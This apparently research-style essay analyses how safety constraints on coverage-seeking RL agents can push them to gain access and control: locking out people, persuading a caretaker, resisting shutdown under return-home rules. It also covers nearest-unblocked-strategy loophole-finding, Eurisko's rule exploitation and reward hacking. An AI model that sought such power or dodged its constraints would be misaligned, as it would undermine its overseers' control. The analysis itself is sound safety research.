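Without a constraint, an agent that must choose one policy for a single episode leaves the door shut. It covers 101 places evenly and reaches 4.615 nats. Opening the door would take 20% of its time, and dividing the rest among 150 rooms would give only 4.509 nats. With the ban as a constraint, the agent opens the door, because doing so gives 4.261 nats and leaving it shut gives 4.111. The share of its time spent behind the door rises from zero to 36%.

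The agent's best policy changes at a budget of about 18%. With a slightly looser budget, the agent never opens the door, but with a slightly tighter one it spends more than a quarter of its time behind it. Lowering the limit from 19% to 17% would therefore give the agent access to 50% more rooms, though a designer would probably expect the change to make it slightly more cautious.

The result is different if the agent may vary its behaviour between episodes and its score is the entropy of its occupancy averaged over all of them. It can then pay the toll in some episodes and not in others. In an episode where it pays, it spends all its remaining time behind the door, since it can visit the other rooms at any other time without paying. If it pays in a fraction q of episodes, the entropy is

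H = h(q) + q × 3.63 + (1 − q) × log N

Here h(q) is the entropy of the choice between the two kinds of episode, and 3.63 is the entropy of an episode with 20% of the time at the panel and the rest divided among 50 rooms. N is the number of rooms the agent uses in the other episodes, which is 100 without a constraint and 60 under the ban. The best fraction is

q = e^3.63 / (e^3.63 + N) = 37.7 / (37.7 + N)

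The option of paying is thus worth as much to the agent as 37.7 extra rooms without a toll. The agent opens the door in 27% of episodes when unconstrained, 35% with the 10% budget, and 39% under the ban.

So the same constraint makes a single-episode agent start opening the door and makes a many-episode agent open it more often. The many-episode agent is also harder to check. Without a constraint, someone who watches three of its episodes has a 38% chance of never seeing it open the door.

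The two kinds of scoring differ because the entropy of an average is never lower than the average of the entropies, and is usually higher. For costs, averaging before or after adding them up gives the same number. Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2024) illustrate the gap in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* with an agent that moves once, to either of two states it can never leave. A single run covers only one of these states, but many runs of a randomizing policy cover both. They prove that the gap disappears for objectives based on long-run averages if every policy leads to a single group of states among which the agent keeps circulating.

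An agent can have perfect coverage on average while covering little in any one run. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) constructs a three-state world in which every policy with the highest state entropy picks a state at random and stays there.

Algorithms usually maximize the entropy of the average state distribution across runs, though *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (2025) observes that in practice people often judge an agent on one run. The best policy for one run may need memory. In a six-step exploration problem in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an agent optimized for single runs covered the states evenly every time. The agent optimized for the average could not take into account where it had already been, and it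 covered the states less evenly in single runs.

The single-episode agent's choice is also all-or-nothing partly because the toll can't be divided. If the agent could hold the door open for part of an episode by spending a fifth of that time at the panel, it could do within one episode what the other agent does across many. It would then hold the door open for about 27% of the episode without a constraint and 39% under the ban.

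### Where the hazards are

In the building, the hazardous rooms are beside the door. The agent can reach the door without entering them, and there are none on the other side. Moving the hazardous rooms can reverse the result.

Suppose N rooms are open and M are behind the door, and that N₀ of the open rooms and M₀ of those behind the door are harmless. If the agent can reach the door without entering a hazard, opening it is worth log((N + M)/N) without a constraint and log((N₀ + M₀)/N₀) under a ban on entering hazards. The ban makes the door more valuable when M₀/M exceeds N₀/N, which means hazards make up a larger share of the open rooms than of the rooms behind the door. It makes the door less valuable when hazards are more common behind the door, and it doesn't change the door's value when the shares are equal.

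All the layouts below have 100 open rooms and 50 behind the door. Without a constraint, the agent spends a third of its time behind the door and gains 0.405 nats from opening it. (For the last layout, this ignores the few steps it takes to cross the hazards.)

| Hazardous rooms | Time behind the door under a ban | Gain from opening under a ban | Effect of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 beside the door | 45.5% | 0.606 | redirection |
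| 40 beside the door, 20 behind it | 33.3% | 0.405 | persistence |
| 40 behind the door | 9.1% | 0.095 | suppression |
| 40 beside the door, some of them blocking the only way to it | 0% | none | suppression |

In the third layout, the agent will also put less effort into opening the door. It still opens the door if that takes no effort, but the longest it will spend picking the lock falls from about 17% of the run to less than 8%. A 10% budget has a milder effect than a ban. With that budget, the agent spends 18% of its time behind the door and gains 0.319 nats from opening it.

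The rule counts only the hazards that designers list, which may differ from the real ones. Designers usually know more about the area where an agent already works than about the areas it could unlock. If they list the hazards in the current area thoroughly but list none for the rooms behind the door, the agent faces the layout in the first row, even if those rooms are full of dangers.

When hazards block the way, a ban on hazardous steps stops expansion completely, but a budget is much less reliable. Suppose the only way to the door leads through five hazardous rooms, with one step in each, and the budget allows five hazardous steps in a run of 1,000. The agent could use those steps just to visit the hazardous rooms, which would raise its entropy by 0.029 nats over the 4.094 it gets by staying in the 60 harmless rooms. Or it could take 543 steps in the harmless rooms, cross once, and take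 the remaining 452 behind the door, which would raise its entropy by 0.622 nats, about 21 times as much.

The agent incurs the cost of the crossing only once and keeps the access it gains, whereas visiting an ordinary hazardous room incurs the same cost per step and brings no later benefit. A coverage-seeking agent with a small budget therefore tends to use it on lasting access first. If the agent had to cross a hazard on every visit to a new room, this advantage would shrink, and a 10% budget would limit the agent to one such visit every ten steps.

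In this layout, tightening the budget increases the agent's time behind the door almost until the budget reaches zero. The agent spends 33% of its time there with no constraint, 41% with a 10% budget, 45% with a budget just large enough for one crossing, and none under a ban. Testing only budgets of 10%, 5% and 1% would therefore suggest that tighter limits increase the agent's time behind the door, while testing only a ban would suggest the opposite.

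The agent can sometimes cross even when its budget is smaller than the cost of a crossing, because the budget usually limits the average cost across runs. With an average of one hazardous step allowed per run, the agent can cross in one run out of five, spend the rest of that run behind the door, and incur no cost in the other four. If its score is the entropy of the average occupancy, crossing this often raises the score by 0.468 nats, three quarters of the gain it would get from a budget that covers a crossing in every run.

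*Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (2020) gives a similar example, in which an action meets the limit on average but breaks it half the time. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a stricter rule, which requires the total cost to stay within the budget with probability 1. Under that rule, an agent limited to four hazardous steps per run could never make the five-step crossing.

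### Movement, errors and unknown costs

The equal division among uncosted states depends on the agent being able to move freely between them. In most environments, the agent can enter a state only from neighboring states, and it must enter each state as often as it leaves. Zahavy and colleagues describe the occupancies that satisfy these conditions as a polytope, a region with flat sides. A cost limit removes part of this region, and the agent's best policy is the one whose occupancy has the highest entropy in what remains.

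Grytskyy, Ramírez-Ruiz and Moreno-Bote (2023), in *A general Markov decision process formalism for action-state entropy-regularized reward maximization*, add one more multiplier, V(s), for each state's flow condition. They interpret it as the value of being in that state. If the only reward is the charge −λc(s), their solution for pure state entropy becomes

d(s) ∝ exp( −λc(s) + max over a of E[V(s′) | s, a] − V(s) )

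where s′ is the next state. Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017), in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, had found the same exponential form for the joint entropy of states and actions. The two V terms were absent under free movement. They make the time in a state depend on where it leads as well as on what it costs.

An example by Grytskyy and colleagues shows how large this effect can be. Two hubs connect n rooms, and each room leads only back to the hubs. The agent has to be in a hub at least every second step, so with 100 rooms the best it can do is spend 25% of its time in each hub and 0.5% in each room. It spends 50 times as long in a hub as in a room, though neither has a cost. If the way to a door runs through places like these, the agent may spend much less time behind it than you would expect from the table for the building.

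The figures are also calculated for an agent that finds the exact optimum, and entropy changes little near its peak. Under the ban, an agent that kept spending a third of its time behind the door, as in the unconstrained case, rather than 45.5%, would lose only 0.03 nats, or 0.6% of its score. A learning algorithm with an error of that size might not redirect any time. The unconstrained agent's choice not to pay the toll is also close, with a margin of about 2%. Experiments are needed to show how near practical algorithms come to the optimum. The result for the blocked door is less sensitive to errors in the policy, because a single crossing improves the score by about 15%.

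The example so far assumes the agent knows that the rooms behind the door have zero cost. Suppose it believes instead that each new room has a 40% chance of being hazardous, the same proportion as among the open rooms, and that it can't check before planning its time. It then treats each one as having an expected cost of 0.4. With a 10% budget, it plans to spend about 19% of its time behind the door, down from 33% with no constraint. The same budget would raise that share to 41% if the agent knew the rooms were safe, so its uncertainty changes the constraint's effect from redirection to suppression.

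A ban strengthens this effect if it applies from the first step of training. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) defines safe exploration by the requirement that every intermediate policy, as well as the final one, satisfy the constraints. An agent under this rule must stay out of the new rooms until it has some way of ruling out a hazard there. Once it learns that the rooms carry no cost, its best policy is again to spend 45.5% of its time in them.

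## Can a safety constraint itself give an agent reasons to gain power?

In the building, the agent can't change whether a room is hazardous or harmless, so the constraint only changes where the agent spends its time. Under many other constraints, the agent's abilities affect how much cost it incurs. A key, a camera or a full battery can then be worth having because it makes the constraint easier to satisfy.

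### Rules that require a way back

One such constraint requires the agent to always be able to get home. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) proposed it in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* because most exploration algorithms assume that an agent can get from any state to any other. Physical machines often can't do this. For instance, a helicopter that has crashed can't fly back to its pad.

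Their formulation uses two policies. The exploration policy π_o takes the agent out from a home state s₀. At a random time T somebody recalls the agent, which is in state S_T by then, and a return policy π_r takes over. The exploration policy is safe at level δ if there is a return policy for which

Pr( π_r brings the agent from S_T to s₀ ) ≥ δ

This probability reflects the agent's ignorance as well as chance. The agent has a belief about which of many possible worlds it is in, and it must use the same return policy in all of them. Suppose the only exit is on the left in half of these worlds and on the right in the other half, and the agent can't undo a wrong turn. A way back exists in every world, but the agent has only a 50% chance of taking it.

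Deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. Moldovan and Abbeel prove this by turning 3SAT, a standard logic puzzle, into a map. A 3SAT puzzle is a list of clauses, each with three alternatives, and a solution assigns true or false to each variable so that every clause has at least one true alternative. To get home on the map, the agent must pass through one location per clause, and it can move on from a location only if the alternative represented there is true. The agent doesn't know which variables are true, so it has a chance of getting home only if the puzzle has a solution.

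Moldovan and Abbeel therefore impose a stricter condition that is easier to check. They replace the possible worlds with a single average world and subtract a penalty for each step whose outcome is uncertain. If a move has probability p of working under the agent's beliefs, the penalty is 2p(1 − p), which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and largest when p is 1/2. The resulting score is never higher than the true probability of getting home. The algorithm first finds the return policy with the highest score, then the exploration policy expected to reveal the most while keeping the score at δ or above. After every step, it updates the agent's beliefs and solves both problems again.

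In the first experiment, an agent explored a grid of squares with random heights from 1 to 5. It could drop down any cliff but climb only one level at a time, and it could see the heights of neighboring squares. Without the rule, it headed for unseen squares and got stuck. Adding the rule increased the share of the map the agent uncovered.

The second experiment simulated a rover on elevation data from a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5. Over 15,000 steps, the explorer without the rule reduced the entropy of its height map by 3,214 and got stuck in a crater. The reduction was 7,680 with δ at 0.98, 12,660 at 0.90, and 35,975 at 0.70. The experiment covered only one stretch of terrain, but even the strictest of these settings, 0.98, more than doubled what the rover learned.

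The rule helped because the ordinary explorer handled uncertainty badly. It planned as if its average guess about the terrain were correct, and a return rule based on the same average did no better than no rule. A coverage seeker that planned perfectly would avoid craters without the rule. Constraints that only put places off limits don't offer this benefit. Safety requirements generally get in the way of coverage, according to *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026), a tutorial on robots that spread their time over an area.

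### What a return rule protects

If the agent knows how its world works, the return rule is equivalent to a cost budget. Let v(s) be the probability of getting home from state s. The rule then requires

Σ d(s)(1 − v(s)) ≤ 1 − δ

so each state has a cost of 1 − v(s), and the budget is 1 − δ. Anything that makes it easier for the agent to get home lowers these costs.

In a version of the building without hazards, the door to the 50 extra rooms locks behind the agent, and only a key opens it from the inside. Without the rule, a coverage seeker has no use for the key. It can spend the first two thirds of its run in the 100 open rooms and the last third behind the door, which gives it the full 5.01 nats.

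Now suppose that somebody may recall the agent, with every step equally likely, and that the agent must have a 95% chance of being able to get home when recalled. Without the key, it can spend only 5% of the run behind the door, and its entropy falls to 4.77 nats. With the key, its entropy is 5.01 nats again. The constraint has made the key worth 0.24 nats, enough to justify spending about 12% of the run fetching it. This is redirection, because the constraint gives the agent a reason it didn't have before to take an unlocking action.

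The same goes for spare fuel, or for stopping other people from blocking the way home. If the model treats "off" as a state with no way back, the rule also gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown. Newer return rules are designed to preserve the agent's options. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends the requirement to environments with random outcomes, so that the agent can continue its task without getting stuck.

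Whether the rule protects anything else depends on how "home" is defined. Moldovan and Abbeel's rover is home when it is back on its starting square, even if it crushed things on the way. But if the home state includes an unbroken vase, an agent that breaks the vase can never return home.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) tested this kind of protection in small grid worlds by rewarding an agent for staying able to return to the starting state. The reward led the agent to take a longer route to avoid a vase. In another world, a box stood in the way, and every route to the goal made the starting state unreachable. The reward no longer favored any route over another, so the agent took the shortest one and pushed the box into a corner, from which it could never be recovered.

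Krakovna and colleagues then rewarded an agent for being able to reach many possible future states, including the starting state. This agent pushed the box aside without trapping it. But in a restaurant with a conveyor belt, it took a dish of sushi off the belt before a customer could eat it, because once eaten, the sushi couldn't be used in any future task. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) had found the same behavior with penalties that compare the world with its starting state. The simple return reward avoided this behavior only because the moving belt made the starting state unreachable whatever the agent did.

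Krakovna and colleagues call this an interference incentive. It exists if some policy earns more of the added reward than a default policy, such as doing nothing, when the task reward is set to zero. In their simplest example, the world changes permanently unless the agent prevents it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent has a reason to prevent the change if future tasks that need the old state are more than 1% as likely as those that need the new one. They removed the incentive by giving the agent full credit whenever it left future tasks at least as achievable as the default policy would have.

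### Control as a way to keep costs low

An agent can also lower its costs by controlling whatever causes them. Suppose somebody pushes a cart around the 100 open rooms and is equally likely to be in any of them. Each step the agent spends in one of these rooms carries a 1% chance of colliding with the cart, which adds 1 to its cost. There is also an alcove that the cart never enters. If the agent divides a run of 1,000 steps evenly among all 101 places, it can expect about 10 collisions.

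The agent can access a camera feed, which would let it avoid four out of five collisions. It can also lock the gate the cart comes in through. The designer attached no cost to either action. The table gives the highest entropy the agent can reach, in nats.

| Limit on expected collisions | No help | Camera | Gate locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.62 | 4.62 | 4.62 |
| 3 | 1.99 | 4.62 | 4.62 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 3.00 | 4.62 |
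| 0 (ban) | 0 | 0 | 4.62 |

The camera and the gate are worth nothing to the agent without a limit, because collisions don't affect coverage. Under a limit of 3, an agent without help has to spend 70% of its time in the alcove. With either the camera or the gate, it wouldn't have to spend any time there. If the agent can request camera access while in the alcove, the request is worthwhile even if it takes almost 70% of the run, because the agent would have to spend that time there anyway.

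With a limit of 1, the camera is no longer enough. Under a ban it is useless, because some risk of a collision remains even with the camera. A stricter limit therefore gives the agent less reason to watch people and more reason to shut them out.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) separates these two kinds of incentive, to observe something and to intervene on it. They often occur together, but an agent can have one without the other. For example, if the agent couldn't affect the cart, it would still want the camera.

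Reserves can also help an agent meet a safety constraint. If a trip usually takes two units of charge but takes four units 10% of the time, an agent that must keep its risk of getting stranded below 5% has to carry four units.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that in many situations no useful notion of power ranks an agent's options, so we can predict little about what the agent will do from a general tendency to seek power. The tendency predicts more when the agent could gain absolute or nearly absolute power. In this example, the gate gives the agent complete control over the only source of cost, and it is at least as good as the camera at every limit in the table.

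### Goals with a finite target

A limit of three collisions is a modest target, but older arguments about AI hold that even an agent with a modest target could have reasons to acquire more resources. Steve Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013) describes a chess-playing robot that would benefit from more computing power and money for chess books and tutors. Playing chess well is an open-ended goal, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the argument to an agent that wants only 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep acquiring resources to check that there really were 32, provided that checking had no relevant cost.

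*A Little Puzzle about Termination*, a forum post about Bostrom's example, considers asking the agent only for a certain probability of success. One commenter describes an agent that does nothing if doing nothing already gives the required probability. The commenter adds that if the probability is too low, the agent has a reason to turn itself into an optimizer. Another commenter would penalize the agent for the resources it uses, which would stop it from checking forever.

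A cost budget works like the required probability. Once the agent expects fewer than three collisions, it gains nothing by making them rarer or by checking its estimate again. A ban is more like Bostrom's example, because an agent that assigns every action some chance of causing harm can never be sure of complying, however many sensors it acquires. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) avoids this problem by assuming that the agent starts in an area already known to be safe and by requiring its safety guarantee to hold only with high probability, set at 95%.

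Thresholds don't remove every tendency towards power, though. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) shows that, for most goals, agents that accept any good enough option also tend to choose from larger sets of options. A larger set contains more acceptable options, so this tendency doesn't mean that the agent needs more power to meet its threshold.

### When standing still is enough

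If an agent can satisfy its limit with little effort, it doesn't need control to do so. In the alcove, for example, it never collides with anything. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) describes agents that respond to penalties in this way. When almost any action has large effects on the surroundings, a strong penalty on impact makes the agent do nothing, while a penalty weak enough to let it act may also allow harmful side effects.

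An agent can meet a permanent safety requirement by standing still only if it can stand still indefinitely. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* points out that an agent can't meet such a requirement by ending the run just before it enters an unsafe state.

It also has to reduce the cost. The alcove does this because the cost covers only collisions that involve the agent. If the designer counted every accident in the building, the cart could still hit other people while the agent sat in the alcove, and the agent could lower the cost only by gaining control.

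The scope of a measure can greatly affect how an agent behaves. In *Information is Power* (2021), Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues placed agents next to two rooms, one empty and one with moving particles that an agent could freeze. An agent rewarded for unsurprising observations often hid in the empty room. An agent rewarded for keeping its beliefs about the whole environment predictable, including the parts it couldn't see, sought out the particles and froze them. Rhinehart and colleagues warn that such an agent might learn to trap or destroy living things around it. Both agents were rewarded for low entropy and had no cost limit, so the result is only an analogy.

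Standing still would keep a coverage seeker within the cost limit but give it zero entropy, so it uses the alcove only to lower its average cost. Murali and colleagues' agent has a different objective, but it could also stay in its safe starting area, since staying put is one of its actions. Its algorithm is instead designed to spend the whole first phase enlarging the area it can certify as safe.

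A coverage seeker would gain less from control if more places were already safe. Under a ban, if N₀ of N places are safe, making the rest safe is worth log(N/N₀). With only the alcove safe, the gain is 4.62 nats. In the original building, where 60 of the 100 open rooms are harmless, it would be 0.51 nats, and with 95 harmless rooms it would be 0.05 nats.

A coverage seeker may not need to move if its state description records what it sees instead of where it is. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, observe that in an unstable world a novelty seeker can be satisfied with watching things change around it. An agent in an alcove with a good view might get as much variety from a passing cart as from a walk.

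If the state records both the agent's position and the cart's, watching the cart doesn't make walking less valuable, because the entropies of independent features add. But the agent has a reason to leave the gate open, since the cart's movements contribute 4.61 nats. With a limit of 3, locking the gate would add only 2.62 nats by letting the agent move freely, so if it had to choose one setting for the whole run, it would leave the gate open.

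## Does the nearest-unblocked-strategy argument apply to coverage seekers?

When the designer bans the hazardous rooms, the agent in the building spends more of its time behind the door. This seems to follow, without any calculation, from an older argument in AI safety about agents that search for one best option. The argument is that if people forbid what such an agent is doing, it will switch to its nearest unblocked strategy, which is the most similar thing that the prohibition doesn't cover. A coverage seeker, however, spreads its time over all its options.

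### The happiness example

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an online reference article, illustrates the argument with an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first the AI tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. After its programmers give it more computing power, it understands more of the world and starts planning to administer heroin to people. The programmers notice in time and subtract 100 points for any event in which the AI administers heroin. A slightly smarter AI then plans to use cocaine. When the programmers penalize every prohibited drug, it considers inventing a new one. When they penalize forcing any psychoactive drug on people, its next plan is to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay humans to do it, and then to run an advertising campaign for heroin. When they penalize persuading people to use drugs, it goes back to helping with the garbage.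 By the time it thinks of altering people's brains to produce extreme amounts of natural opiates, nobody can edit its goals against its will.

In each round i, the AI has preferences U_i, and the best option it can find, X_i, is something people don't want. They add a penalty P_i, which gives the AI new preferences U_(i+1), and it behaves acceptably until it discovers more options. Its new optimum, X_(i+1), is very similar to X_i but just different enough to avoid the penalty.

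Arbital lists three preconditions for this cycle. First, the AI must choose actions by their consequences, or run some other search in which whatever favored a blocked strategy also favors similar ones. Second, the domain must be too rich for people to describe every relevant alternative. Tic-tac-toe is simple enough that a designer who forbids the center square can check that none of the other eight squares serves the same strategic purpose. Third, people must lack a complete specification of what they value. Chess programs have one because the rules settle which final positions count as wins, so nobody has to keep patching a program's definition of winning.

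According to Arbital, a single instruction such as "make people happy, but not in worthless ways" would not end the cycle, because the word "worthless" would have to cover everything people care about. A designer who could encode all that wouldn't have needed the patches. The single word "poisonous" likewise describes a very complicated set of molecules.

### Eurisko's fleets

Eurisko, a program that Stanford computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote to discover new rules of thumb, went through a small version of this cycle in the early 1980s. One of its tasks was to design fleets for Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in which each player spends an imaginary trillion credits on futuristic ships. Lenat writes in *EURISKO* that the game has more than a hundred pages of rules and about 50 parameters per ship. The program altered a fleet, simulated battles between versions, and turned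 the differences between winners and losers into design rules that guided its next alterations.

Most human players brought about 20 large ships, each with one huge gun. The game's designers had built a mathematical model that favored the same kind of fleet. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armored, with many small weapons. It won the national tournament in 1981.

The fleet also exploited the rules. One of its ships was so small and agile that practically no enemy could hit it. If the fleet was losing, this ship could hold the line alone while the others withdrew for repairs, and then the battle would effectively start again. The rules also required players to hold some ships back as fuel tenders, and Eurisko used warships for this. Lenat (1983), in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, explains that the idea came from one of Eurisko's rules of thumb, which suggests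 letting one thing fill two roles. When enemies damaged a ship at the front, it traded places with one of the tenders.

The organizers responded by banning repairs and making it slower for ships to trade places. They also banned Eurisko's fighters that could reach battle without a carrier. According to Lenat, the rule changes created more loopholes than they closed. In one new design, a damaged ship sank itself so that it wouldn't reduce the fleet's agility.

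Eurisko won again in 1982. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports that the organizers had announced the final rules only about a week before, but Eurisko's more general rules of thumb still worked. The organizers then told Lenat they would stop holding the tournaments if Eurisko won in 1983, and he withdrew it.

Eurisko's case meets all three preconditions. Eurisko searched for whatever won battles, there were far too many possible fleets for anyone to check, and the rules didn't capture what kind of contest the organizers wanted. But its substitutes were not always close to the strategies that had been blocked. The self-sinking ship did a similar job to trading places, since both got damaged ships out of the line, but most of the 1982 fleet was very fast and had no armor, the opposite of the 1981 fleet.

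This case isn't a clean test of prohibitions, because the new rules also changed prices and made large weapons much cheaper. The search wasn't fully automatic either. Lenat removed bad design rules after about every 12 hours of running time, and he gave the program only 40% of the credit for the first win.

### A coverage seeker already uses the substitutes

Eurisko needed one winning fleet. Suppose the agent in the building has a similar goal, with a fixed reward for each room. The best room gives 10 and the next best gives 9.9, so the agent spends all its time in the best room. If the designer bans that room, the agent spends all its time in the next best, where it previously spent none. If a coverage seeker with access to all 150 rooms loses one, it raises the share of its time in each remaining room from 0.667% to 0.671%.

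When heroin is blocked, the happiness AI moves to cocaine because it scores well for the same reasons. A coverage seeker that can move freely divides the time it withdraws from a banned room equally among all the uncosted rooms, regardless of how close or similar they are to the banned one, so "nearest" does not describe where that time goes.

So a coverage seeker meets the first precondition only in a weak sense, because it replaces what it loses by doing more of everything it was already doing.

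A coverage seeker can find substitutes for a blocked state in a simpler domain than an ordinary maximizer can, because any uncosted state will do. If the designer banned the center of a tic-tac-toe board, a coverage seeker moving around the board would spend an eighth of its time on each of the other squares instead of a ninth, even though none of them has the center's strategic value. A richer domain gives the agent more uncosted states to spread into, and some of them may also lead to further access.

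People can completely specify coverage, as they can winning at chess, because anyone with the occupancies can calculate it. The cost list, however, only partially describes harm. The coverage seeker also goes wrong in a different way from the happiness AI. Nobody who asked for happiness meant forced heroin, but finding and exploring an unexpected new region fits the meaning of coverage.

This difference can help designers. In the happiness example, the programmers learn about cocaine only after banning heroin. A coverage seeker that runs unconstrained in a simulation for long enough visits every state it can reach, so its designers can see heroin, cocaine and the rest in one run. The simulation still has to contain the hazards, and the designers have to recognize them.

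In the comments on Arbital's article, Paul Christiano agreed with the basic argument but doubted its practical importance. He thought people were unlikely to build systems that maximize something and rule out bad solutions with ad hoc penalties, because the approach "looks totally doomed". Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that their real disagreement was about whether advanced AI would maximize anything over a rich space of options. Yudkowsky expected that it would, even if its designers meant it to seek approval instead. Constrained coverage seekers are much like the systems Christiano thought people were unlikely to build, since they maximize entropy subject to a list of cost constraints. Researchers do build them, though mostly for simulated environments.

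### When the original argument returns

A coverage seeker spreads its time over all the places it can reach, but it needs only one way to open a door. Suppose the agent could fetch a key, which takes 2% of the run, pick the lock, which takes 8%, or persuade a caretaker to open the door, which takes 20%. It would spend that time in a single harmless room, so it chooses the quickest method and fetches the key. If the designer bans taking the key, it picks the lock, just as the happiness AI moves from heroin to cocaine.

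If the designer bans lock-picking too, the agent gives up, because opening the door is worth only about 17% of the run. But if the designer has also banned the hazardous rooms, opening the door is worth about 25% of the run, and the agent turns to the caretaker. The ban on hazards has therefore added a step to the chain of substitutes that involves influencing a person.

Places become substitutes for each other when the agent has too little time to visit them all. Take an agent whose score is the entropy of a single run of 80 steps. Without a ban, it can visit 80 of the 100 open rooms once each. That is the highest possible score for 80 steps, so opening the door adds nothing. With the hazardous rooms banned, the agent has only 60 rooms, and its best run visits 20 of them twice. Opening the door now adds 0.35 nats if it takes no time, and the agent would then spend at least a quarter of the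 run behind it. Opening the door would still raise the score if the lock took 11 steps.

An agent scored on its average over many runs would seek the 50 rooms behind the door with or without the ban, because it could visit different rooms in each run. In the control-panel example, too, the single-episode agent opened the door only under the ban.

Scoring single runs also makes the agent's problem harder. In *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022) prove that the agent can then do best with a deterministic policy that remembers where the agent has been, but that finding the best policy is NP-hard. In large environments, designers will therefore usually have to accept an approximation.

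An imperfectly trained agent may not be using all the available states when a penalty is added. Many learning algorithms improve a policy by small changes, so a penalized agent is likely to try variations on its current behavior first. The "nearest" strategy is then the one closest to what the agent has already learned. Arbital gives the example of a weak chess program that keeps throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board for strange reasons. If its programmers forbid that, it may well throw the queen onto the left edge for the same reasons.

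*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly looks for ways a language model is exploiting its reward during training and adds a penalty for each. Some rarer behaviors disappeared within a few training steps, and the system retired their penalties. Others persisted, so the list of penalties tended to grow. One repeated pattern kept spreading until a penalty covered it explicitly. These models were not coverage seekers, but the results show that a trained system can respond to penalties one at a time without learning a broader rule.

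New abilities can also restart the cycle. In the happiness example, each round begins when the AI discovers new options. Similarly, a coverage seeker's reachable set can grow while the cost list stays the same. Suppose the agent keeps opening new wings of the building, each with 50 rooms, 20 of them hazardous but not on the list. At first the ban keeps the agent out of every hazard. The agent spends 18% of its time in hazards after opening one wing and 25% after opening two. As it opens more wings, this share approaches 40%, which is what it would be with no ban.

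Once the agent has opened a wing, the designer can list its hazards, but the agent will then open another. The cycle of patches repeats, although the agent isn't drawn toward rooms that resemble the banned ones. As a remedy, Arbital suggests letting an AI act only within categories that people have actively approved. A cost for leaving a permitted region works this way, because entering a new wing incurs the cost until somebody approves that wing.

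### Learning the rule behind the patches

The cycle assumes that an agent treats each patch as a separate rule. Stuart Armstrong questioned this in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, with the example of a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase. Its designers forbid breaking white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and the next patches cover blue, red and mauve-turquoise vases. Armstrong proposed that the robot should instead treat the patches as examples and learn what they have in common. Even the first patch requires some learning, because the robot has to recognize white vases in any place and any light.

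Armstrong hoped that this could go much further, so that an AI given rules against breaking vases, vacuuming the cat, using bleach on paintings and obeying drunk people might infer that it shouldn't imprison small children. He left open whether a designer could supply enough examples, and whether the AI might instead learn to manipulate the people giving them.

One commenter was optimistic because neural networks for vision generalize well to new images. Training tends to find simple rules first, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colors. The same commenter suggested that an AI unsure of its reward would avoid actions close to ones with a large known penalty. Another commenter pointed out that the simplest rule can be the wrong one. If people give rewards by pressing a button, the simplest explanation is that the button press causes the reward, and an AI that learns this will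 try to get the button pressed.

Someone else objected that the example was unrealistic. They argued that a child whose grandfather shouts at him for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that he may break blue ones, and that engineers know their systems well enough to write more general patches. The reply was that the vases were only meant to illustrate the point. In a later comment, the writer, apparently Armstrong, says he no longer really agrees with the "old post" but doesn't specify which part he disagrees with.

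There is some evidence that corrections can generalize. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI agents had developed training methods to reduce failures such as deception in language models. The best method for reducing deception also worked outside the situations used in training and on a model 4.5 times larger. This is encouraging for learned rules, but the experiment tested language models, not agents that deliberately seek unfamiliar states.

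If the learned rule is imperfect, a coverage seeker has one advantage: it spends little time in each hazard the rule misses. Suppose the agent has opened the first of the new wings and learned to recognize nine out of ten unlisted hazards. Of the 20 in that wing, it misses two. It divides its time evenly among 92 rooms, so it spends 2.2% of its time in those two hazards. An ordinary maximizer would spend all its time in one of them if that room offered the highest reward. But the maximizer might never enter either, while the coverage seeker will certainly visit both.

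Spreading visits thinly also slows learning if the agent has to learn about each place separately. In a model of learned restrictions, *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) gives the probability that an agent still does something people never reward in a particular situation. After n experiences of that situation, it is

α / (α + β + n)

where α and β describe how inclined the agent was at the start to do it or not. With both equal to 1, an agent that has been in one room 900 times has about a 0.1% chance of breaking the rule there. An agent that spreads 900 visits evenly over 150 rooms has been in each room six times, so the chance is 12.5% in every room. Learning that carries over from one room to another would reduce this. A built-in prohibition produces no violations at all, but an agent with one can't learn that the prohibition was a mistake.

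None of this limits the agent's power unless it infers a rule about power from its examples. Examples about vases, cats and paintings suggest a rule against damage, which wouldn't stop the agent from opening a door. If the designer also forbids taking the master key and copying an access card, the agent is more likely to infer that it shouldn't take access nobody has granted. If it learned and followed that rule, the constraint would suppress expansion.

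### Theorems about omitted attributes

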